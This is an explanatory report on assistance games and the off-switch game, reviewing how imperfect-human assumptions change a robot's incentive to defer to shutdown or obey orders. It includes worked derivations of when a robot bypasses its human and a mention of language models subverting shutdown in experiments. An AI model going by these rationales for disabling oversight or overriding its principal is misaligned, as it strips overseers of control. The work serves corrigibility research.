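# Assistance games with less idealized humans: which assumptions have been relaxed, and what happened to the safety guarantees

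## What the original theory assumes about people and what it promises

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The machine, which researchers call the robot even if it has no body, receives the same payoff as the person. Only she knows what that payoff depends on, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. The model comes from research on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its users want. Designers usually write down an objective for the machine to optimize, and they often choose the wrong one. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

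*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its other name, CIRL. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of algorithms that observe someone's behavior, assume that she pursues her own goal well, and infer the goal that would explain what she did. CIRL changes IRL in two ways. First, the robot helps the person achieve the goal it infers instead of adopting that goal as its own. After watching someone make coffee every morning, it should help her get coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. Second, the human is also a player in the game, who knows that the robot is learning and can choose her actions accordingly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) states the design as three principles taken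 from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the robot's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is uncertain at first about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

A robot of this kind has an incentive to learn, ask questions and accept correction, so nobody has to program those behaviors in separately. However, the proofs that it has this incentive assume an idealized human.

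### The parts of the game

Take a woman who is cooking for a party with the help of a kitchen robot. The menu is soup, salad or some of each, and she has not told the robot which. Written as an assistance game, the kitchen has these parts:

- a set of states, which describe what lies chopped, puréed or untouched on the counter at a given moment;
- two sets of actions, one for her and one for the robot, which may differ (only the robot can purée tomatoes);
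- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a hidden reward parameter θ, which she observes and the robot does not. Here θ is a number between 0 and 1: a portion of soup is worth θ to her and a portion of salad 1 − θ;
- a single reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which pays both players the identical amount;
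- a common prior, meaning the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of θ, which both players know before play begins;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance picks θ from the prior, and only the human sees it. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The definition has hardly changed since. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses it, including the common prior, but has the human move first in each round and the robot respond.

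A solution is a pair of policies, one rule of behavior for her and one for the robot, and the optimal pair has the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a planner can find it by solving a problem with a single decision-maker and a partly hidden state, which is far easier than the general problem of two players who each have private information. This works because θ is the only hidden information in the game, so the robot can compress everything it has seen into its belief (its current probabilities for the values of θ) without losing anything it needs. This optimum assumes, however, that the two "coordinate perfectly before" she learns θ.

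### Why an expert demonstration is not optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the human shows the robot how an expert would do the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about paperclips and staples to prove that such a demonstration is not always the most helpful one. The same numbers apply to the kitchen example.

While the robot watches, the woman makes two soups, two salads, or one of each. Then she leaves, and the robot cooks alone, making either 90 portions of one dish or 50 of each. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely.

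If she acts as an expert, she makes two soups when θ is above 0.5, two salads when it is below, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. If she makes two salads, the robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its best response is to act as if θ were 0.25, the average of that range, and make 90 salads. If she makes one of each, its best response is to make 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she likes salad slightly better. Two salads are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two salads. The robot then adds 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot would have made 50 of each, for a total of 51. For every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), her best reply to a robot that expects an expert is to make one of each rather than act like an expert. The robot then has no reason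 to change its response, so the new pair of policies is stable.

In this example, teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3 averaged over all values of θ. The benefit can be much larger when there is more to convey. In a simulated navigation task, a program playing the human steered a robot across a grid, and the robot then had to act on what it had inferred. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the goal. With three features in the reward function, regret fell from 11.3 after expert demonstrations to 0.2 after instructive ones, and with ten features it fell from 16.1 to 4.3. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the second-best spot so that the robot learned about both. The teacher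 and the robot were both programs, so these results show what teaching could achieve but not whether people teach this way.

### Literal, pedagogic and pragmatic

The example contains two kinds of human, and each calls for a different kind of robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) define all four. A literal human simply pursues her goal. A literal robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she is literal, as IRL does. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to show a literal robot what her goal is. A pragmatic robot interprets her actions as signals chosen partly for that purpose. Milli and Dragan call this last one a "pedagogic robot". The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it describes a listener who asks why the speaker chose these words and not others.

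Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) introduced the terms "pragmatic" and "pedagogic" to the study of assistance games in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. In the paper's cooking example, the human wants a good meal, and she teaches the robot only to the extent that a better-informed robot helps her get one.

Fisac and colleagues use a kitchen as their test domain. Soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach, and only soup needs the tomatoes puréed. A woman wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At her second turn she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this and never works out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that a woman who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added the spinach by now, so she must want soup. In a version with four recipes and a perfectly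 rational human, Fisac and colleagues calculated that the literal pairing cooks the right dish 71% of the time and the pedagogic-pragmatic pairing always does.

A literal robot may not only learn slowly but also pursue the wrong goal. Suppose salad has two equally good first steps, chopping tomatoes or chopping spinach, while soup has only one, chopping tomatoes. The woman wants soup, so she chops tomatoes. A literal robot considers this certain if she wants soup and gives it a probability of one half if she wants salad, so the odds of soup double. If the robot's probability for soup was b, it is now 2b/(1 + b). Starting from one quarter, the robot reaches 40%, and it goes on making salad. Greater care by the woman does not help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling and proved it in general. In their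 own example, the two players build a figure from blocks. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the right figure was below one third, no move the human could make on her turn would keep a literal robot from completing the wrong one. A pragmatic robot completed the right one from any starting belief that did not rule it out. That result holds in the limit of a perfectly rational human, in games where every goal has its own signal and sending the signal carries no penalty.

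To describe people who make mistakes, most of this literature uses one formula, named after the physicist Boltzmann. The human chooses action a with probability

P(a | θ) = exp(Q(a; θ)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′; θ)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(a; θ) is the total payoff she can expect after taking action a. For a literal human Q reflects only her own progress with the task, and for a pedagogic human it also includes what the robot will do in response. The noise level τ sets how random she is. If chopping the spinach is better than waiting by one unit, she gets it right 99% of the time at τ = 0.2, 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 55% of the time at τ = 5. As τ approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit her choices become pure chance. Readers of the original papers need to watch the symbols: Fisac and colleagues write β for 1/τ, whereas the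 off-switch paper below writes β for τ itself.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee in Russell's example, has a reason to resist shutdown because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

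Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot that is unsure of its objective has the same reason. They reduced the question to one decision. The kitchen robot is about to purée all the tomatoes, which is right for soup but would ruin a salad. Let U be the value of this to the woman. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the payoffs below, with the value of "off" set to zero.

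| Robot's choice | She would allow the action | She would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

With a rational human, waiting is never worse than either alternative. The proof takes three steps.

1. If the robot acts at once, it expects the average of U under its belief, E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Without consulting her it can therefore expect at most the larger of E[U] and 0.
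2. If it waits, a rational woman lets it proceed exactly when U is not negative. The payoff is then U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0).
3. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

If the robot gives some probability to a positive U and some to a negative U, waiting is strictly better. Suppose it believes with 60% probability that she wants soup, so that puréeing is worth +10, and with 40% probability that she wants salad, so that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, switching off has a value of 0, and waiting has an expected value of 6. Waiting is better than acting at once by 4 because her veto prevents a 40% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that when the robot's belief about U is bell-shaped,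 the advantage of waiting grows as the belief spreads out and shrinks as its average moves away from zero.

The result closely resembles a classic theorem about the value of information. Someone who decides alone can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first, since she can ignore it. In the kitchen, the evidence is the woman's response, which reveals whether U is positive or negative before the tomatoes go into the blender, and waiting for it has no downside. The result could fail if the robot learned nothing about U by waiting. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, waiting would mix the payoff of acting with the payoff of being off, and could never beat the better of the two. A robot that is already certain of U also learns nothing from her. It is indifferent to waiting if she is perfectly rational, and prefers to bypass her if she might choose wrongly. When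 the robot is uncertain and the human makes mistakes, whether waiting is better depends on the balance between its uncertainty and her tendency to err.

In later work, Benavoli and colleagues recast the game so that the robot first learns from a message giving the human's preferences among some options. They again proved that the robot stays under the supervision of a rational human. *The Off-Switch Game* raises two reservations. The human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the model. If there were others, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Designers also cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is unsure of everything will not find a useful plan to propose. In the paper's calculations, the human gained most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

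### Six idealizations

The results so far use a person with six convenient traits.

- She knows her goal. She observes θ at the start and it never changes. A cook who discovers while tasting that she does not care for the soup is outside the model.
- She acts optimally. In the off-switch game she never vetoes a good plan or approves a bad one.
- She coordinates with the robot in advance. This matters because several conventions can work equally well. Fisac and colleagues give the case of a blue and a red button: blue may stand for a blue object or, just as consistently, for a red one, and the convention fails only if the two players hold different versions of it.
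- She sees everything relevant. As Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out, the early analyses let both players observe the full state of the world.
- She is alone. There is one θ, and no husband who would rather have stew.
- The robot models her correctly. Her true θ is among the possibilities the robot considers, the prior is accurate, and she really follows the rule by which the robot expects her to act.

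The theory's creators knew these assumptions were demanding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", and a year later Fisac and colleagues called rationality and prior coordination "nontrivial assumptions". Each safety result depends on only some of the assumptions, however, so it matters which ones support which result.

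### Four safety properties

The reassuring part of the theory comes down to four properties.

| Property | What it means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Letting the human decide, including by switching the robot off, is never worse by the robot's own estimate than bypassing her | She chooses rationally and knows what the action is worth to her |
| Shared payoff | Neither player gains by misleading the other, because both want the same result | There is one human, and the robot's payoff is exactly hers |
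| Joint optimality | The robot's computed policy is the best available one for the human it actually serves | The robot's model of her is correct, and the two have coordinated |
| Open information | The robot has no reason to hide or distort what the human sees | She sees everything relevant and acts optimally on it |

The off-switch game's theorem is that the robot defers to the human. The proof holds for any belief the robot has about the human's utility U, even a badly mistaken one, but the robot must be right about how competent the human is. The theorem also assumes that the human is fully informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) makes this explicit by stating that the robot can always defer to a human who is both perfectly rational and fully informed.

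In an assistance game, the human and the robot share a payoff by definition. This separates assistance games from the economic theory of employers and employees, where the employee has interests of his own. Benavoli and colleagues proved a version of this property for their variants of the off-switch game, in which the human has no incentive to lie in her message. The property rules out deception at the other player's expense, but signals can still be literally inaccurate. When the cook with θ = 0.49 makes one portion of each dish, a robot that takes this literally concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly false, and both players are better off for it.

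Joint optimality is the most fragile of the four, because the robot computes its policy from a model of the person. Even a correctly computed policy can be poor if she is literal but is modeled as pedagogic, or if she wants a dish that the model leaves out.

The first papers hardly discussed whether a robot would hide information from the human, because they assumed she sees everything. The question arises when she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues define interference with observations as choosing an action that tells the human less when another action would have had the same effects and told her more. They proved that if the robot knows nothing that the human does not also know, there is always an optimal pair of policies without such interference. The proof also assumes that the human acts optimally, but she does not have to see everything as long as she sees as much as the robot does.

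When a researcher replaces an idealization with a more realistic assumption about people, each property gets one of four verdicts. "Preserved" means that a proof or measurement shows the property still holds with nothing added. "Preserved under a condition" means that it holds only if a further requirement is met, such as a limit on how noisy the human is. "Weakened" means that someone has found cases in which it fails or has measured a loss. "Not tested" means that work on the relaxation did not examine the property. This is common because many experiments measure only how well the task went. For example, a study that counts how often a robot cooks the right dish provides no evidence about deference unless the robot also had a way to bypass the cook.

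## The off switch with a human who makes random mistakes

The off-switch theorem assumes a perfectly rational human, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped this assumption later in the same paper. Their motivating case is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. A toddler could hardly tell if the car were driving badly, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the argument does not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

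### The incentive to wait

The human is now noisily rational. With only two options, worth U and 0 to her, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/τ)),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot proceed. The more is at stake, the more reliable she becomes. If U is 0, she is as likely to press the switch as not, but at τ = 1 she approves an action worth +5 99% of the time.

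The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

This holds for any belief. To see what it depends on, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed the robot's belief about U is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean μ and variance σ². A standard identity then gives, for any smooth function f, E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)], where f′ is the slope of f. The derivation then takes three steps.

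1. With π in place of f, waiting is worth μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′].
2. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ²·E[π′] − μ·(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch.
3. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. What remains is σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she lets the robot proceed.

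In both cases the probability is that of a correction, C, meaning that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The two cases therefore share one formula:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

E[π′] is her average sensitivity to value, meaning how much her chance of approving rises, on average, per unit of improvement in the action. For a noisily rational human it equals E[π(1 − π)]/τ, so it can never exceed 1/(4τ). The formula multiplies it by the variance because her ability to tell good actions from bad ones helps only if the robot is unsure how good the action is. The subtracted term, |μ|·Pr(C), is the expected value that would be lost to her corrections if they were unrelated to U, as a power cut would be. If her approval became less likely as actions improved, E[π′] would be negative and the robot would never wait for her.

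The table applies the formula to a belief with mean 1. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Standard deviation σ | Noise level τ | σ²·E[π′] | μ·Pr(C) | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | near 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

At σ = 2, a noise level of 3 is enough to make the robot bypass her. If the robot is less certain (σ = 4), it waits for the same human. At any finite noise level, waiting is the best choice if the robot's belief is spread out enough. But for any fixed belief, enough noise makes waiting a mistake, unless the belief's mean is exactly 0. In that case the robot has no preference between acting and switching off for her to overrule, so it always waits.

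A robot with a negative incentive to consult her switches itself off if μ is negative. It bypasses her only when it expects its plan to be beneficial and considers her judgment too poor to be worth consulting, as in the example of the car with the toddler.

### A robot that is certain

If the robot is certain of U, the variance is zero, so the human's sensitivity to U adds nothing to the robot's incentive to defer. The incentive becomes −|U| times the probability that she chooses wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that a robot that is certain of the goal defers only to a perfectly rational human. For example, if the action is worth +10, then even if she vetoes such actions only 1% of the time, the robot expects to lose 0.1 by waiting, so it acts without her approval.

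The corollary matters for engineering because many learning systems produce a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this on 1,000 simulated people. The robot received 30 noisy comparisons from each person and used one of four methods to estimate what that person valued. When it kept only the most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. With the other three methods, which also tracked uncertainty, it deferred in some runs, and the choice among the three made little difference.

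They also proved that the robot defers only if it is uncertain under a second model, in which the human makes no random errors but cannot distinguish between two options of nearly equal value. In a further variant, answering the robot is a burden to her. A robot that is certain then never defers, even to a rational human, because asking would burden her without providing any useful information. An uncertain robot asks only if the expected gain outweighs the burden.

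### A worked example

The following example was made up for this report. The kitchen robot is again about to purée the tomatoes. This is worth +2 if the woman wants soup, which the robot considers 80% likely, and −3 if she wants salad. Acting at once therefore has an expected value of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.

| Noise level τ | She approves if she wants soup | She approves if she wants salad | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait |
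|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 5% | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 73% | 18% | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The incentive reaches zero at a noise level of about 2.3, and beyond that the robot bypasses her. At τ = 3, she still stops the blender 73% of the time when it would ruin her salad. She loses her veto mainly because she also stops the blender when it would make soup she wants. These needless vetoes lower the average value by 0.54, while failures to save the salad lower it by only 0.16. The combined loss of 0.70 exceeds the 0.60 that a perfect veto would add.

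Unnecessary shutdown requests threaten safety less when a system always obeys than when it decides for itself whether to obey, as the robot in an assistance game does. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call a human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever she should expect to be better off with the system shut down, even if she also requests it when there is no need. They proved that a system cannot leave a vigilant human worse off on average if it always obeys her, keeps her vigilant and can always be shut down without harm. For the robot in an assistance game, they proved only that it shuts down when it should if several conditions hold. One condition is that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily, since unnecessary requests give the robot a reason to ignore her.

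### When the robot misjudges her

The robot acts on its estimate of the noise level, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates τ as 3 when the true value is 1. It purées the tomatoes without giving the woman a chance to object, and earns 1.0 on average when waiting would have earned 1.38. If it estimates τ as 1 when the true value is 3, it waits and she can still veto the purée, but it earns 0.90 on average instead of 1.0.

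The two mistakes sometimes lose similar amounts of value. With this belief about the tomatoes, the robot loses at most 0.60 by wrongly bypassing her, when she is perfectly rational, and at most 0.50 by wrongly waiting, when she is flipping a coin. The stronger reason to err on the side of trusting her is that the robot may also be wrong about the soup. If she definitely wants salad, a robot that bypasses her loses the full 3, while one that waits loses 0.81 on average even at τ = 3, and 0.14 at τ = 1. The robot's calculation omits this protection because it assumes its own 80% estimate is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that errors in the robot's model of the reward can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines repeated orders when the robot assumes the wrong noise level or the wrong set of goals.

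A robot can overestimate her noise even when she has made no mistake. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues considered a person who must choose between two options she cannot compare, for example because each is better by a different one of her standards. If asked twice, she may choose differently, and the robot will interpret the reversal as irrational. Companies that train language models on human preferences usually collect them by asking people to pick one of two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. If a robot estimated τ from such data, it would count her indecision as error and defer to her less. Benavoli and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption that she can always rank two options.

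### Beliefs of any shape

Neither the bell-shaped belief nor the Boltzmann formula is essential. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to remove both. They objected that a human who errs at random is not a proper player in a game, because game theory assumes that players are rational. They therefore moved the randomness from her choices to her goals. With only two options, someone who picks the worse one behaves exactly like a rational person who wants the opposite. So before play begins, chance determines what the action is worth and whether the human has her own utility function or its negative. She then plays perfectly, and the robot sees the result of neither draw.

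The robot's decision then depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for her;
- g, its average value if it is good;
- b, the average size of the loss if it is bad;
- r₊, the probability that she decides correctly about a good action;
- r₋, the probability that she decides correctly about a bad one.

Switching off is worth 0, acting at once is worth p·g − (1 − p)·b, and waiting is worth p·r₊·g − (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·b. (The theorem as printed has r₋ where 1 − r₋ belongs, but its proof has the right term.) The robot prefers acting to waiting when

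p·(1 − r₊)·g > (1 − p)·r₋·b.

The left side is the value she would destroy with needless vetoes, and the right side is the harm she would prevent with justified ones. For the tomatoes at τ = 3, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.44, so the robot bypasses her and gains 0.10 over deferring to her, as before.

This inequality shows the trade-off behind deference more clearly than the Gaussian formula does, and it allows the human to be better at spotting bad plans than at recognizing good ones. But it is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. The five numbers are sufficient only if her error rate among good actions does not depend on how good they are, and likewise for bad ones. This holds in the tomato example because there is only one good value and one bad one. It fails for the noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, so her mistakes do less harm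 than the averages imply. For the bell-shaped belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and a human with τ = 1, the five numbers give an incentive to wait of 0.04, whereas the full calculation gives 0.21. A robot that used the shortcut would fail to consult some people it should. The expression for Δ at the start works for any belief and any pattern of errors.

Benavoli and colleagues raise a different objection, that a human who minimizes her own utility is counterintuitive. Such a person would indeed be strange, but the assumption causes no problem when there are only two options, because the only wrong choice is also the worst one. With three or more options, a person who makes a mistake may well pick the second best, and modeling her as someone who wants the worst would make her seem far more dangerous than she is.

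### A map of when robots ask

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, plot the condition on a graph. A "corrigible" machine is one that accepts correction. One axis shows the robot's belief about which of two situations it faces, and the other shows its belief about how likely the human is to choose correctly. Asking the human is the best move in one region of the graph, and a designer can try to choose beliefs that keep the robot there.

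When a single robot's action would do as much good if right as harm if wrong, the robot should ask the human when she is more likely to be right than its own best guess. If it is 50% sure, any human who is right more than half the time is worth asking, and if it is 80% sure, she must be right more than 80% of the time. Dable-Heath and colleagues reduce the original off-switch game to such probabilities, arguing that only the order of preference matters, not the size of the payoffs. The tomato example contradicts this. At τ = 2 the woman is right only 75% of the time and the robot's guess is right 80% of the time, yet waiting is better by 0.06 because the salad she might save is worth more than the soup she might delay.

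Their main theorem concerns a program that defends a computer network against an attacker. The defender can make either of two moves or ask a human, who has seen the attacker's move and picks the better reply with probability p. The defender asks if its expected payoff from asking exceeds that from each of its own moves, which gives two inequalities. Three values of p show how they work:

- At p = 1 the defender asks whenever it has any doubt about which reply is better.
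- At p = 1/2 she is flipping a coin. Her advice is worth the average of the two moves, which cannot beat the better one, so the defender never strictly prefers to ask.
- At p = 0 she reliably picks the worse reply, and it never asks.

Averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-move games, the region is roughly a triangle. The rationality required of the human rises almost linearly with the defender's certainty. In a random sample of three-move games, the region still exists, but its edge is curved. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders with many moves or many attackers to ask less, because they learn less from each of the human's answers.

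With one robot and a noisily rational human, more noise always weakens the robot's incentive to wait, but this pattern can fail when two robots share a supervisor. Dable-Heath and colleagues studied two robots that are unsure whether their choices interact. They may be in a game where each robot has a best move whatever the other does, or in one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on the other robot's move. For some beliefs, a robot became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. There were still conditions under which both robots asked the human, but a designer of such a system cannot assume that robots will defer more to a more rational supervisor.

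An appendix contains the conjecture that a robot learning from its supervisor's feedback may start inside the region but drift out of it as it grows certain of what she wants, if she is less than perfectly rational. This extends the corollary about robots that are already certain to robots that become certain over time. Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far a robot's beliefs can move from their initial settings, but they tested neither the conjecture nor this remedy.

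### Buying deference with uncertainty

Doubt makes a robot more likely to defer, so a designer might add some, but too much makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this choice. Their designer builds a robot for customers whose tastes vary in a known way, and the robot gets a noisy reading of what its own customer wants. The designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by programming it to treat this reading as less reliable than it is.

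The tomato example shows one way value is lost. Suppose the woman has τ = 3 and the designer wants the robot to wait anyway, so that she can veto its action. He sets its belief that she wants soup to 60%, although the evidence supports 80%. Under that belief, the expected value is 0 for acting at once and 0.47 for waiting, so the robot waits. But she still wants soup 80% of the time, so waiting yields 0.90 on average, which is 0.10 less than the 1.0 from acting at once.

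In the calculations, a given level of deference sacrificed more value as the number of possible actions increased, since the human can only approve or reject the one the robot proposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that oversight is likely to be harder to secure for systems that make more complex decisions. Dable-Heath and colleagues add that an agent which asks before every action is no longer usefully autonomous. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more broadly that technical solutions impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and asks whether the danger is well enough established to justify it.

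How worthwhile the adjustment is depends on how much one trusts the robot's evidence. If the 80% is accurate, the 0.10 is wasted, but if the robot is overconfident, as a system with a faulty model of the human's goals would be, the same adjustment may bring its belief closer to the truth without any loss.

### The verdict on deference

When the human makes random mistakes, the robot still defers to her only if it is uncertain enough, relative to the noise in her decisions, that it expects to gain more from her justified vetoes than it loses from her needless ones. The theorem therefore no longer holds for every belief the robot might have. It fails for every robot that is certain its plan is good, and for many that are merely confident.

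The condition also applies only to the simple setting in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived it, with a single decision; they left longer interactions to future work. The human's response is the robot's only source of information in this setting. Noise makes that restriction more important, because the less her response reveals, the more the robot could gain by learning about her goal in some other way. She is also fully informed, whereas *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* models a human who may lack information that the robot has. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the assumptions that the robot values learning and that, if it does, it is certain to learn what people actually prefer.

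The human and the robot still share a payoff, but her random mistakes complicate the claim that she has no reason to mislead the robot. Benavoli and colleagues proved that claim for a human whose only limitation is that she cannot tell close options apart. They found that when she errs at random, a misleading message can be her best move in a single round. They expect honesty to be best over repeated rounds but have not proved it.

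## Repeated orders from an imperfect human and a robot with a wrong model

In the off-switch game, the woman answers one question about one plan. A household robot would take orders from her every day and learn a little about what she wants from each one. Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell studied this longer relationship in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They asked how often a robot that learns from orders should still carry them out, and how its disobedience affects her when it is wrong about what she cares about.

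### Why disobedience can serve her better

At each step the human orders an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. Every action has a set of features, such as how long a dish takes or how spicy it is. The reward is the sum of these features, each weighted by how much the human cares about it, and these weights are the hidden θ. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. To keep the analysis simple, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect the situations it faces later.

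A robot can have a reason to avoid hearing an order if it must then obey it. This can happen in the off-switch game, where a robot that waits for the human's answer must accept it. Neth gives the example of a robot that thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable, but it becomes the worse choice if her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading. If the robot could ask and then book anyway, it would never expect less than 40. The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* is free to ignore orders in this way, so it never has a reason to avoid hearing them, though it may have reason to disregard them.

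Milli and colleagues proved that the best such robot never expects to earn less than one that always obeys:

1. Today's action does not affect tomorrow, so the best policy is to pick whichever action has the highest expected reward, given all the orders so far.
2. The reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward is what it would earn if the weights equaled their average under the robot's current belief. The best robot therefore acts as if that average were the truth.
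3. Carrying out the order is one of the available actions, so the best action has at least as high an expected reward.

They also proved that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. A rational human's order is the best action under every set of weights that could have led her to give it, so it is also the best action under any average of those weights. If she makes mistakes, the robot can do better by disobeying.

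Suppose the woman orders soup or salad every evening with noise level τ = 1, and always prefers the same dish by one unit. She orders that dish 73% of the time. The robot starts with no information about which dish she prefers. It cooks whichever dish she has ordered more often, and follows the latest order if there is a tie.

| Evening | Robot cooks the dish she prefers | Robot cooks the dish she ordered |
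|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | 82% | 80% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |
| Long run | 100% | 73% |

An obedient robot stays at 73% forever. The learning robot eventually follows her only when she orders what she really prefers. Simulations by Milli and colleagues, with ten actions, ten features and τ = 2, show the same pattern.

The robot learns more slowly from a more erratic human, but it eventually improves more on her choices. At τ = 3, the woman orders the right dish only 58% of the time. By the fifth evening, the learning robot does 7 percentage points better than that, and it eventually does 42 points better. At τ = 1, the corresponding improvements are 14 and 27 points.

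### Three ways to learn from orders

Averaging over every possible set of weights takes too much computation in complex settings, so engineers often use a single best guess. A robot can use the most probable weights given both its prior and her orders, or it can ignore the prior and use the weights that make her orders most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). Any of these methods reaches the greatest possible advantage in the long run if its estimate converges to the true weights, but they respond differently to her early orders.

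If the size of the weights is limited, the maximum likelihood robot obeys the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It obeys any first order that a robot using either of the other methods would obey. A robot with a prior may refuse the first order, because its prior can be strong enough to outweigh the evidence from that order.

Maximum likelihood also protects against a wrong noise level. In the Boltzmann formula, doubling both the noise and all the weights leaves the woman's behavior unchanged. A robot that assumes twice the true noise therefore infers weights twice as large and ranks the actions the same way. The theoretically optimal robot, which uses a prior, lacks this protection. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that the woman prefers soup, and she orders salad. If it assumes τ = 1, it still gives soup a probability of 60% and overrules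 her. If it assumes τ = 0.5, soup falls to 35% and it makes the salad. Maximum likelihood protects only against errors in the noise level, though. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not really choose by the Boltzmann formula, and other errors about how people choose can distort the inferred goal.

### Features the robot leaves out

In further simulations, Milli and colleagues gave maximum likelihood robots too many features or too few. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model. They still earned more than an obedient robot, and in time learned that the extra features did not matter. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than if they had always obeyed.

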